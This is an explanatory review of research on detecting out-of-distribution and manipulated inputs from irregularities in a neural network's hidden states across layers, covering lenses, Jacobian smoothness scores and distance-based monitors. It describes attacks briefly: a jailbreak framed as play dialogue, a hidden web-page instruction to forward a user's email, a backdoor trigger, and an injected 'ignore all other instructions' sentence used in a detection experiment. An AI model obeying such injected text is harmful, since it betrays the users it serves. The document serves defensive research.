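# Layerwise Representation Instability as a Signal of Out-of-Distribution or Manipulated Inputs

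## How does a network build up a representation layer by layer?

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the new list to the next layer. The last layer's numbers determine the output, such as a label for an image or the next word of a text. On ordinary inputs, these lists tend to change fairly regularly from layer to layer. Layerwise representation instability, or layerwise instability, is any departure from that regular pattern. Researchers have proposed it as a warning sign because an input unlike the training data, or one written to manipulate the model, might disturb the pattern in the intermediate layers even when the output looks normal.

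Such a detector could learn what is normal from ordinary inputs alone, so nobody would have to collect examples of every attack in advance. It could also flag an input before a language model starts its reply. Only experiments can show whether the intermediate stages carry a usable signal, and these experiments rely on a common set of tools.

### Hidden states and the running sum

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, each vector has 1,600 numbers, and the vectors pass through 48 layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The sequence of hidden states from the first layer to the last is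 the input's trajectory across layers. "Trajectory" here does not refer to the sequence of steps an AI agent takes or of words in a reply.

A transformer layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state going into layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the calculation that the layer performs, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The hidden state at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every update so far. After the last layer, the network rescales this sum and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

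The running sum makes it sensible to compare one layer with another. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) observed that a network could do the same computation while rotating its vectors arbitrarily at every layer, which would make the intermediate vectors look like nonsense. Two things discourage this. Each layer only adds to the total, so it can very easily learn to leave the vector unchanged, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a single big one. Some of the regularity across layers therefore comes from the architecture and the training method, and we would expect it on every kind of input. A detector needs an additional regularity that familiar inputs have and others lack.

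### Probes and lenses

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a small classifier on it, called a probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a probe after each layer of a trained network without altering the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of held-out images. The error fell at nearly every step, to 94% after the first block of layers, 77% about halfway through and 31% after the last block.

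A layer cannot add information about the image that was not already in the pixels, but it can change the form of that information. Across the layers, the classes move apart until a simple classifier can separate them. Probes need careful interpretation because even random layers can lower their error. In a small digit-recognition network that had not yet been trained, the random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe shows that a property is easy to extract at some depth, but not whether training put it there or whether the network uses it.

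A probe needs labelled examples of the property in question. A lens does not, because its target is the model's own prediction. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, takes an intermediate hidden state and applies the network's final step to it early:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

The result is a next-token prediction for every layer, and these predictions can change between layers even when nothing is wrong with the input. When GPT-2 processed a sentence that broke off at "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at intermediate layers before the prediction changed to "oregressive". In another example, a sentence repeated an earlier phrase and the obvious next word was "plasma", but "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

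The logit lens works well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, reported, the top prediction in more than half of the layers is often just the input token again. They gave two reasons. The updates still to come may not average out to zero, so leaving them off introduces a bias, and the directions in which hidden states vary drift with depth, so a matrix fitted to the final layer misreads earlier ones. Their tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

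$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts the correction until the lens's prediction is as close as possible to the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. The same paper also tried the tuned lens as a detector of prompt injections. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a large model, training 482 lenses on a model with 70 billion parameters. They caution that lens readings are observational and do not by themselves establish causes. They ranked the components of an 8-billion-parameter model by how much toxic language the lenses showed there, and again by how much intervening on each component reduced toxicity. The two rankings were in somewhat opposite order. An alarm can still work without causal evidence, since it needs only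 a reliable correlation. But a correlation without a known cause may fail when circumstances change, and attackers have an incentive to change them.

### Where an answer settles

One way to describe a trajectory is by the depth at which the answer becomes fixed. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, called this the prediction depth and measured it in image classifiers. They stored the network's representation of every training image at a series of depths. For a new image, they found the 30 nearest stored images at each depth and took a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which that vote and all later votes match the network's final answer. If the votes over six layers are frog, bird, plane, bird, bird, bird, and the network answers "bird", the prediction depth is four. The vote for "bird" at layer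 two does not count because the vote at layer three was "plane".

Prediction depth tracks how difficult an image is to classify. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different random portions of the data and found that the networks classified images with a small prediction depth more accurately and more consistently. But a network can also settle early on a wrong answer, as happened when birds in flight against a blue sky were classified as aeroplanes. The researchers also found images that middle layers classified correctly and later layers misclassified. On the 100 clearest cases, using the vote at layer 4 instead of the network's own answer raised accuracy from 25% to 98%.

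For language models, Belrose and colleagues replaced the vote with the tuned lens and defined prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. They tested whether this depth rose, as they expected, with how late in training the model had settled on each answer. On a task of recognising paraphrased questions, the measured depth depended on the lens, and the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens for the same model and questions.

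Late settling is also very common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models on Wikipedia text. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions, and later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions. Function words and punctuation settled earlier than nouns and verbs. In answers several tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers to settle. A monitor that treated late settling as suspicious in itself would flag many ordinary nouns, so it has to compare each token with others of the same kind.

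### How cleanly it forms

Two inputs whose labels settle at the same layer can still differ in how strongly their neighbours support those labels at each layer. In the nearest-neighbour test, 16 votes out of 30 can yield the same label as 30 out of 30. Baldock and colleagues also tracked the share of votes. It climbed steadily with depth on easy images, but on ambiguous ones it stayed low through the early layers and reached only a middling level by the end. Other measures of this kind are how far apart the classes lie at each depth, how closely adjacent layers agree, and how smoothly the network's state changes from one layer to the next.

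The size of a change between layers can be a misleading measure of instability. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly, and asked why an intermediate answer can already match the final one while the scores of the candidate answers keep changing. Part of the change raises or lowers all the scores together, which cannot affect which answer wins. Part of the rest favours the answer that is already ahead. An instability score that adds up all the change would include a good deal that has no bearing on the answer.

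Smooth change in hidden states from layer to layer does not show that the layers are doing useful work. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that in models that generate text by filling in blanks, hidden states might change gradually because the layers are doing little. Decoding the intermediate states provided the evidence of useful work, since late layers predicted the finished text far better than early ones.

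### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile ones

The detectors are meant to catch several kinds of input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the data a model trained on, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, for example by presenting a request for bomb-making instructions as dialogue for a play. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in the model's input to override its task, such as a line hidden in a web page telling an assistant to forward the user's email when the user asked only for a summary. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears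 only when a trigger is present. For example, a spam filter might pass any message containing a certain odd phrase.

An unfamiliar input can be harmless and even easy to classify. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews and found that they did better on Yelp reviews than on film reviews, because the Yelp reviews were longer and offered more clues. Hostile inputs can also look familiar. An injected instruction may be a plain English sentence, and a backdoor trigger is part of the poisoned data the model was trained on. If the trigger looks anomalous at all, it is only relative to the calibration set, the ordinary inputs used to establish a detector's normal range of scores.

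### Distances and error rates

Many detectors rest on a measure of how far a hidden state lies from the usual ones. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and that on ordinary inputs each averages zero, typically strays by about one unit, and rises and falls with the other (a correlation of 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in a straight line, about 2.8 units. But the first fits the pattern and the other breaks it. Mahalanobis distance captures the difference:

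$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. It comes to 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought this measure to image classifiers, scoring each image by its squared distance from the nearest class average. They did so at several depths, and features from earlier layers often gave a better signal than the final ones.

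A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks (or other anomalous inputs) that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the attacks.

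A high AUROC can hide a poor detector. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and house numbers as the foreign images, the plain Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.94. Yet at a threshold that let 95% of the ordinary images through, it caught only 55% of the foreign ones. Combining the scores from all layers raised the AUROC to 0.98, a modest-looking gain, and the detection rate to 91%. (Readers of the original should note that it counts ordinary images as the "positives", the reverse of the usage here.)

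When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 95 attacks but also flags 4,995 harmless prompts, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real.

### The hypothesis

Jelenić and colleagues proposed a testable version of the central idea: during training, a network learns to transform inputs smoothly between layers, in natural steps from concrete features to abstract ones. Out-of-distribution data would not fit those steps, so its representations should change less smoothly, especially in the upper layers, where features are most specific to the task. Their measurements of how training changes the layers supported this account for some combinations of model and data but not others.

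Using layerwise instability to detect manipulated inputs as well as unfamiliar ones requires a further assumption. A jailbreak may be fluent prose of a kind the model has processed millions of times. If its representations still change irregularly across layers, something other than novelty must be the cause, perhaps a conflict between complying and refusing that the layers resolve late or erratically. That is plausible but far from obvious. Ambiguous photographs, rare nouns and hard exam questions also produce late or wavering predictions, so a detector that separates attacks from easy everyday prompts might be responding only to difficulty. A better test would compare attacks with harmless prompts that are just as hard and similarly worded.

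## Do unfamiliar inputs take a less regular path through the layers?

Natural distribution shift is a simpler case than manipulation, because nobody has designed the inputs to evade a detector. If networks process unfamiliar photographs and texts as regularly as familiar ones, layerwise instability is a poor starting point for catching attacks. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, and the results for models that generate text are less favourable.

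### Smoothness between adjacent layers

Jelenić and colleagues turned their hypothesis about smooth steps into a score called BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection). It measures how strongly a layer reacts to tiny changes in the hidden state it receives. The Jacobian matrix $J_\ell$ records these reactions: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the next hidden state per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the current one. BLOOD squares every entry and adds up the squares, a quantity known as the squared Frobenius norm:

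$$\phi_\ell(x) = \lVert J_\ell(h_\ell)\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1,i}}{\partial h_{\ell,j}}\right)^2.$$

A high value means that the layer pulls neighbouring hidden states apart, which BLOOD treats as a sign of unfamiliar input. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates and the Jacobian for some input were

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score would be 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6. If the 2 in the corner were 0, the score would be 2. The score measures how sensitive a layer's output is to changes in its input, not how far the layer moves the hidden state. A layer that added the same large vector to every hidden state would move them all a long way but still score 2, because the distances between them would not change.

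Hidden states in the models that Jelenić and colleagues tested have 768 numbers, so each Jacobian has almost 590,000 entries. To avoid computing them all, they drew two random vectors $v$ and $w$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and used the fact that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w^\top J v)^2\right] = \lVert J\rVert_F^2.$$

In the two-by-two example, let each entry of $v$ and $w$ be +1 or −1 at random. The squared product is 16, 4, 4 or 0 with equal probability, and the average is again 6. The researchers used 50 pairs of random vectors for each transition, so the scores are estimates. They tried averaging the scores over all transitions and using only the last transition's score. Neither version needs the training data, which is useful for a downloaded model whose makers have not published it.

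They trained RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two 12-layer language models with a little over 100 million parameters each, on eight text classification tasks. The foreign texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied corpus. A selection of the AUROCs, averaged over five training runs, shows how much the results varied:

| Model and familiar data | BLOOD, all transitions | BLOOD, last transition | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
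|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.506 | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.854 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 0.775 | 0.620 | 0.736 | 0.826 |
| RoBERTa, patent categories | 0.872 | 0.895 | 0.702 | 0.974 |
| ELECTRA, question types | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| ELECTRA, patent categories | 0.861 | 0.967 | 0.786 | 0.983 |

Softmax confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer, and low confidence counts as suspicious. It was one of six competing detectors that, like BLOOD, need only the model. The better version of BLOOD beat all six in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But a user has to pick a version beforehand, and the version that uses only the last transition came first in 10. Mahalanobis distance, which requires the training data, beat both versions in every combination except ELECTRA on question types.

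The choice of layers matters a lot. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the score did no better than guessing when averaged over all transitions, while on news topics the average did much better than the last transition. Results also varied between training runs. The last transition's AUROC of 0.728 on film reviews has a standard deviation of almost 0.10 across the five runs, so its lead of about 0.01 over softmax confidence is weak evidence that it works better.

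### How training creates the difference

To find the source of the difference in smoothness, Jelenić and colleagues compared each model before and after training on a task. The upper layers changed most, and the gap between familiar and foreign texts was also widest there. On every task, there was at least a 77% chance that training had moved ELECTRA's hidden states further for a random familiar text than for a random foreign one. This fits the idea that the transformations start out rough everywhere and training smooths the region where the training texts lie.

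RoBERTa did not fit this account on its four harder tasks, where the corresponding probability was only 34% to 56%. The researchers suggest that fitting a hard task requires adjustments so large that they roughen the surrounding space as a side effect. That would also widen the gap, and on Amazon reviews the roughness for foreign texts did increase during training.

If this is right, a simple task should weaken the signal, since the model can learn it without disturbing the rest of the space. They tested this by reducing three of the harder tasks to two classes each. With two patent categories instead of nine, AUROC on ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717 for BLOOD and rose from 0.786 to 0.932 for softmax confidence. Across the six simplified settings, AUROC fell for BLOOD in five, though only slightly in some, and rose for softmax confidence in all six. Softmax confidence probably improved because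 a two-class task has fewer ambiguous texts, so low confidence more often means that the text is out-of-distribution.

Among image classifiers, both versions of BLOOD worked well in a pre-trained vision transformer. In convolutional networks trained from scratch, where more of the learning takes place in the lower layers, the score from the last transition was useless or misleading. When a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs was tested on pictures from a crop-disease dataset, that score had an AUROC of 0.14, because the unfamiliar images usually passed through the last transition more smoothly than the familiar ones. The average over all transitions reached 0.86 on the same images. What BLOOD measures therefore depends on how the network was trained, and someone using it on an unknown model would not know in advance which layers to rely on, or even whether high scores are the suspicious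 ones.

### New topics and new sources

The One Billion Word texts differ from the training data in almost every respect. Jelenić and colleagues also tried two subtler shifts. To change the topic, they trained on half of the categories in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other half as unfamiliar inputs. To change the background, they kept the task the same but switched the source from film reviews to Yelp reviews.

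On new topics, BLOOD had an AUROC of 0.616 with RoBERTa, against 0.695 for softmax confidence. BLOOD did better than softmax confidence on the new source, scoring 0.627 against 0.543 with RoBERTa and 0.594 against 0.430 with ELECTRA. Softmax confidence did worse than guessing with ELECTRA because the longer Yelp reviews were easier to classify. The researchers speculate that a new topic shows up mainly in the output, where no class fits, while a new source changes how the network encodes the text even if the text is easy to classify.

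This is some of the best evidence that intermediate layers can show a shift that isn't visible in the output. But the effect is small, and the experiment did not compare texts of equal length.

### The layers as one curve

BLOOD scores every transition separately. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) instead treated an image's scores at successive layers as a single curve and compared it with a typical one. They first computed the average hidden state $\mu_{\ell,y}$ of the training images in each class $y$ at each layer $\ell$. For a new image, the score at a layer is the length of its hidden state along the direction of each class average, weighted by the probability $p_y(x)$ that the network gives the class:

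$$d_\ell(x) = \sum_y p_y(x)\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert \cos\angle(h_\ell,\mu_{\ell,y}).$$

Dividing each layer's score by the largest value in training puts the layers on a common scale. The mean of the rescaled training curves is the typical curve $\bar u$, and the final score multiplies the new curve $\bar d(x)$ by it layer by layer:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \bar d_\ell(x)\,\bar u_\ell.$$

A low value marks an image as out-of-distribution. The method needs no examples of such images, whereas earlier methods often used some to decide how much to weight each layer.

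With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method's average AUROC over four out-of-distribution datasets was 0.945, compared with 0.930 for the best of twelve competing methods. On a vision transformer, the method scored 0.868, below the 0.882 of a Mahalanobis score on the second-to-last layer. Using Mahalanobis distance to compute the points of the curve raised the method's score to 0.888.

Dadalto and colleagues also checked whether the extra layers helped. On a third network, DenseNet-121, their score averaged an AUROC of 0.905 using only the second-to-last layer and 0.924 using the whole curve. Most of the gain came from close-up images of textures, where the AUROC rose from 0.907 to 0.975. On photographs of species from iNaturalist, it fell from 0.952 to 0.928. Four standard anomaly detectors applied to the same curves averaged between 0.801 and 0.870, all worse than the single layer,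 so adding layers can evidently do harm if they are combined badly.

The foreign curves differed in shape as well as height, but the score does not measure shape. Suppose the typical curve over three layers is (0.5, 0.6, 0.8). An image that follows it exactly scores 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.25. An image with the jagged curve (0.9, 0.2, 0.85) scores 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.68, which is also 1.25. The score is an inner product, which the researchers acknowledge is equivalent to a linear model. It is a weighted sum of the layers' values, so listing the layers in a different order would not change it. The results therefore support reading several layers, but they are not evidence that an irregular sequence is what distinguishes foreign images.

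### Class routes and transition surprise

A July 2026 study of vision models comes closer to testing the sequence itself. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, started from the possibility that two images reach similar final representations by way of different intermediate ones. For each class $c$, they averaged the hidden states of the training images at every layer. The resulting sequence of averages $\mu_\ell^c$ is the class route. An image's residual is its departure from the route at a given layer:

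$$r_\ell(x) = h_\ell(x) - \mu_\ell^c.$$

The true class of a new image is unknown, so the method assigns the class whose average is nearest at the last layer. A small neural network, trained on ordinary images only, then predicts each residual from the one before. Writing $\hat r_{\ell+1}$ for the prediction, the transition surprise adds up the squared errors over all layers and all coordinates $d$:

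$$D(x) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_d \frac{\left(r_{\ell+1,d}(x) - \hat r_{\ell+1,d}(x)\right)^2}{\hat\sigma_{\ell,d}^2}.$$

The denominator is the average squared error on ordinary images. An error of 0.3 adds 9 to the surprise if the prediction for that coordinate is typically off by 0.1, but only 1 if it is typically off by 0.3. An image can therefore follow an unusual route without being flagged if each step is predictable from the last.

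This only makes sense if a residual helps predict the next one. To check, the researchers fitted linear predictors to correctly paired residuals and to pairs in which the earlier residual came from a different image. Shuffling leaves the distribution at each layer unchanged and breaks only the link between an image's own states. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of variation the prediction explains. For DeiT3, a vision transformer, $R^2$ on CIFAR-10 was 0.772 with correct pairs and −0.007 with shuffled ones. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the figures were 0.417 and −0.003. Correct pairs gave the higher $R^2$ in all 16 tests.

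We would expect a strong link in any network whose layers add to a running sum, whether or not the link helps detection. The control confirms that the predictor has a pattern to learn, but it used only ordinary images, so it cannot show that unfamiliar images break that pattern.

For detection, De la Jara and colleagues did not use the surprise by itself. They added it to an existing score $S_0$ computed from the final hidden state:

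$$S(x) = \tilde S_0(x) + 0.3\left[\tilde D(x) - a\,\tilde S_0(x) - b\right].$$

The tildes mean that both scores are on a standard scale. The constants $a$ and $b$, fitted on ordinary images, remove the part of the surprise that the existing score already predicts. The weight of 0.3 was fixed in advance for all models and datasets. A later check found that every weight from 0.1 to 1 helped on average. The largest average gains came at weights above 0.3, but the risk of making some individual cases worse also grew.

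The main test covered 38 pretrained vision models on four benchmarks, or 152 comparisons. (Detection on a fifth benchmark, of handwritten digits, was already close to perfect.) The test first combined transition surprise with Mahalanobis++, a version of Mahalanobis distance that rescales hidden states to the same length. Adding transition surprise reduced the false positive rate at 95% detection in 131 of the 152 comparisons, by 4.33 percentage points on average. It helped in all 76 comparisons with the small CIFAR photographs and in 55 of the 76 with ImageNet.

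The gain was larger for images that differed more from the training data. When the images were very different, as house numbers are from animals, the average false positive rate fell from 24.8% to 19.2%. For unfamiliar images of objects similar to those in the training data, it fell only from 42.9% to 40.8%. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that the network confidently places such an image in a familiar class, and that the image then follows that class's path through the layers. A monitor set to catch 95% of these images would still flag about two in five ordinary ones.

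Two controls tested whether any extra score would have helped as much. On a subset of 24 comparisons, adding random noise instead of transition surprise raised the false positive rate every time. Adding Relative Mahalanobis, another score based on the final state, lowered the rate by 3.12 points, and then adding transition surprise lowered it by another 2.71. So transition surprise contains information that neither of these final-state scores has.

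The gain from transition surprise shrank to 2.69 points (with improvement in 106 of 152 comparisons) when the baseline was X-Mahalanobis, a detector that already pools features from several layers. For similar foreign images, the gain was 0.64 points (with improvement in 74 of 152). This suggests that part of the benefit comes from access to the intermediate layers, but probably not all of it, since X-Mahalanobis added less to Mahalanobis++ than transition surprise did (1.46 points against 3.40 on the smaller set).

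### Does the order of the layers matter?

De la Jara and colleagues tested whether each state leads to the next, as words like "trajectory" and "dynamics" suggest, by training five kinds of predictor in both directions. Predicting an earlier residual from a later one was easier than the reverse in every case. Performance also held up when they put the layers in a fixed scrambled order. Predictors with access to the whole preceding sequence, including recurrent and attention-based ones, detected foreign images no more reliably on average than the simple one-step network.

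A simple example shows how the backward result can arise. Let $X$ be drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the earlier state be $(X, 0)$ and the later state $(X, X^2-1)$. The later state still contains $X$, so a linear predictor can recover the earlier state perfectly. In the forward direction, a linear predictor cannot produce the squared term and accounts for only a third of the variation, even though the later state was computed from the earlier one. Which direction is easier to predict depends on the predictor and on how the states are encoded, so it is not evidence about cause and effect.

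Scrambling has a similar limitation. A fixed reordering destroys no information, and a predictor trained on the scrambled sequence can learn the new order. A more informative experiment would give an equally powerful model the same hidden states as an unordered set. If that model detected foreign images just as well, the order would be irrelevant. De la Jara and colleagues say any claim about order requires this comparison, and they limit their own claim to continuity across depth.

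Later layers may drop details that would have shown an image to be foreign, which is a plausible explanation of their results that doesn't depend on the order of the layers. For example, an animal classifier has little use for a photograph's fine texture once it has identified a dog. A detector that reads the middle layers can still use those details, which fits the large gain on textures that Dadalto and colleagues found. If this explanation is correct, "instability" somewhat overstates what these detectors pick up, since a foreign image's representation may be unusual at some depth without changing erratically from one depth to the next. BLOOD is less open to this objection because the Jacobian describes the transition between layers.

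### Language models that write text

Class averages and class routes can only be computed for models that sort inputs into classes. A language model that generates text has no short list of classes, as *AP-OOD* (2026) notes in proposing a detector for summarization and translation. Detectors for these models therefore need another standard of regularity.

In an early study, *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that the final hidden state is a poor guide to whether a math problem is unfamiliar, because answers to very different problems are all short strings of digits and symbols. They trained the 32-layer model Llama2-7B on simple arithmetic word problems, then gave it problems from ten other sets, including algebra, geometry and number theory. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens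 of the model's answer. On familiar problems, the change in this average from one layer to the next rose after about layer 20 and soon fell again, a pattern they call early stabilization, while on unfamiliar problems it stayed high.

Their trajectory volatility score first computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $f_\ell$ between the averaged hidden state and the familiar ones at the same layer. It then averages the changes in that distance over the $L$ transitions:

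$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|f_\ell - f_{\ell-1}\right|.$$

Distances of 4, 5, 4 and 5 give a volatility of 1, and distances of 4, 12, 6 and 15 give about 7.7. Distances of 40 at every layer give zero, so the score misses an input that is consistently far from the familiar ones. In this respect, it measures irregularity rather than unfamiliarity.

Wang and colleagues report that the method outperformed the established detectors on mathematical reasoning. However, they counted a dataset as out-of-distribution if it was beyond the original model's abilities, so the changes in late layers might reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Their theoretical argument is also weak, because it treats the hidden states at different layers as independent, while in a transformer each layer's hidden state is the previous layer's plus an update.

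*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports a broader and more discouraging test on five language models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. Saghir summarized each input's trajectory with nine numbers, including how the direction of change varies between adjacent layers and how widely the tokens spread at different depths. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance of these nine numbers from their average on 200 to 250 ordinary texts.

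Saghir first checked the effect of text length, by comparing ordinary and anomalous texts only within the same ranges of length. One existing score, adapted from a method for detecting hallucinated replies, separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. After matching for length, this dropped to 0.530. It had been detecting little more than length. An adaptation of the volatility score of Wang and colleagues moved the other way on spam, from 0.528 to 0.805, but stayed below 0.5 on toxic conversations and hate speech. (It used the tokens of the input and not of the answer, so this is no direct replication.)

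Saghir's own distance score withstood the matching on some tasks. On held-out spam its AUROC was 0.742. It reached 0.792 on a test built from encyclopedia entries and 0.687 on one built from news articles, though on film reviews it was 0.507, no better than chance. On several other tasks it ranked the texts backwards:

| Anomalous texts | Distance score | Classifier trained on labelled examples, same nine numbers |
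|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.444 | 0.644 |
| Toxic conversations | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | 0.614 |

The classifier can distinguish the groups using the nine numbers, but the texts meant to be anomalous tended to lie closer to the ordinary average than ordinary texts did. The result for toxic conversations is uncertain on the held-out data, but a separate test on toxic comments from another source, with the procedure fixed in advance, was also slightly below chance, at 0.467. Across the four original tasks and five models, 19 of 20 results were on the same side of chance as in the main model.

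A group can be closer to a reference point on average even if its centre is further away, because its average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus the group's spread around that centre. For example, if ordinary texts are at −3 and +3 on a line and anomalous texts are at 1.5 and 2.5, the anomalous centre is further from a reference point at 0, but every anomalous text is closer to it than every ordinary one. The hate-speech texts also had a more distant centre and a tighter spread than ordinary texts. The centre's distance added 0.38 to their average squared distance relative to ordinary texts, and the tighter spread subtracted 2.08.

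Saghir then stretched or shrank the anomalous group around its own centre until its spread matched that of the ordinary texts. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, which had been easier to detect partly because of its wider spread. This adjustment requires labels, so a working detector could not use it. Reversing the score for the affected tasks would also require labelled examples of the anomaly, and it would raise the AUROC for toxic conversations only to 0.543.

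Saghir does not establish why the toxic and hateful texts cluster so tightly. But these texts were anomalous only relative to the reference set, and the models' training data very likely included plenty of insults and irony. Jelenić and colleagues' explanation depends on training a network on one narrow task, which leaves the surrounding space rough. A general-purpose language model has no comparably narrow region, so their explanation gives little reason to expect rougher steps on texts like these.

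## Does manipulation change how a prediction takes shape?

Saghir measured the geometry of hidden states and found that toxic and hateful texts scored as more typical than ordinary texts. Another approach is to use a lens to read the model's prediction at each layer, since an attacker usually wants to change the prediction. If early layers favour the answer to the user's question and later layers favour the attacker's answer instead, the lens could show the change.

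Misleading examples in a prompt can cause a model to replace a correct early prediction with a wrong final one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave language models a few examples with wrong answers before each question. Answers decoded from earlier layers were often more accurate than the models' final answers. Belrose and colleagues found the same with the tuned lens in three other models, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. They reasoned that other anomalous inputs might also produce an unusual sequence of predictions.

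### Injections into multiple-choice questions

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They gave it nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without an injected sentence that told it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer, picked at random from the options.

The researchers used the tuned lens to record the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer. For questions with two possible answers, they instead recorded the difference between the two log-probabilities. They then joined the numbers from all layers into one vector per prompt. In a model with 36 layers, a question with four possible answers gives a vector of 144 numbers.

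Two standard algorithms then looked for unusual vectors. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random coordinates, and treats a vector as unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. Local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a vector with the density around its nearest neighbours. If a vector lies about three units from its neighbours, and they lie about one unit from theirs, the factor is roughly 3, whereas a typical vector scores about 1. Both algorithms were trained only on clean prompts, so they had no examples of the attack.

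| Questions | Tuned lens, isolation forest | Tuned lens, local outlier factor | Logit lens, local outlier factor | Distance at middle layer | Accuracy without and with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1%, 0.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3%, 0.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3%, 0.0% |
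| QQP (paraphrased questions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7%, 6.5% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9%, 49.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8%, 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5%, 24.7% |
| SciQ (science quiz) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5%, 62.6% |
| MC TACO (common sense about time) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40, 0.06 (F1 score) |

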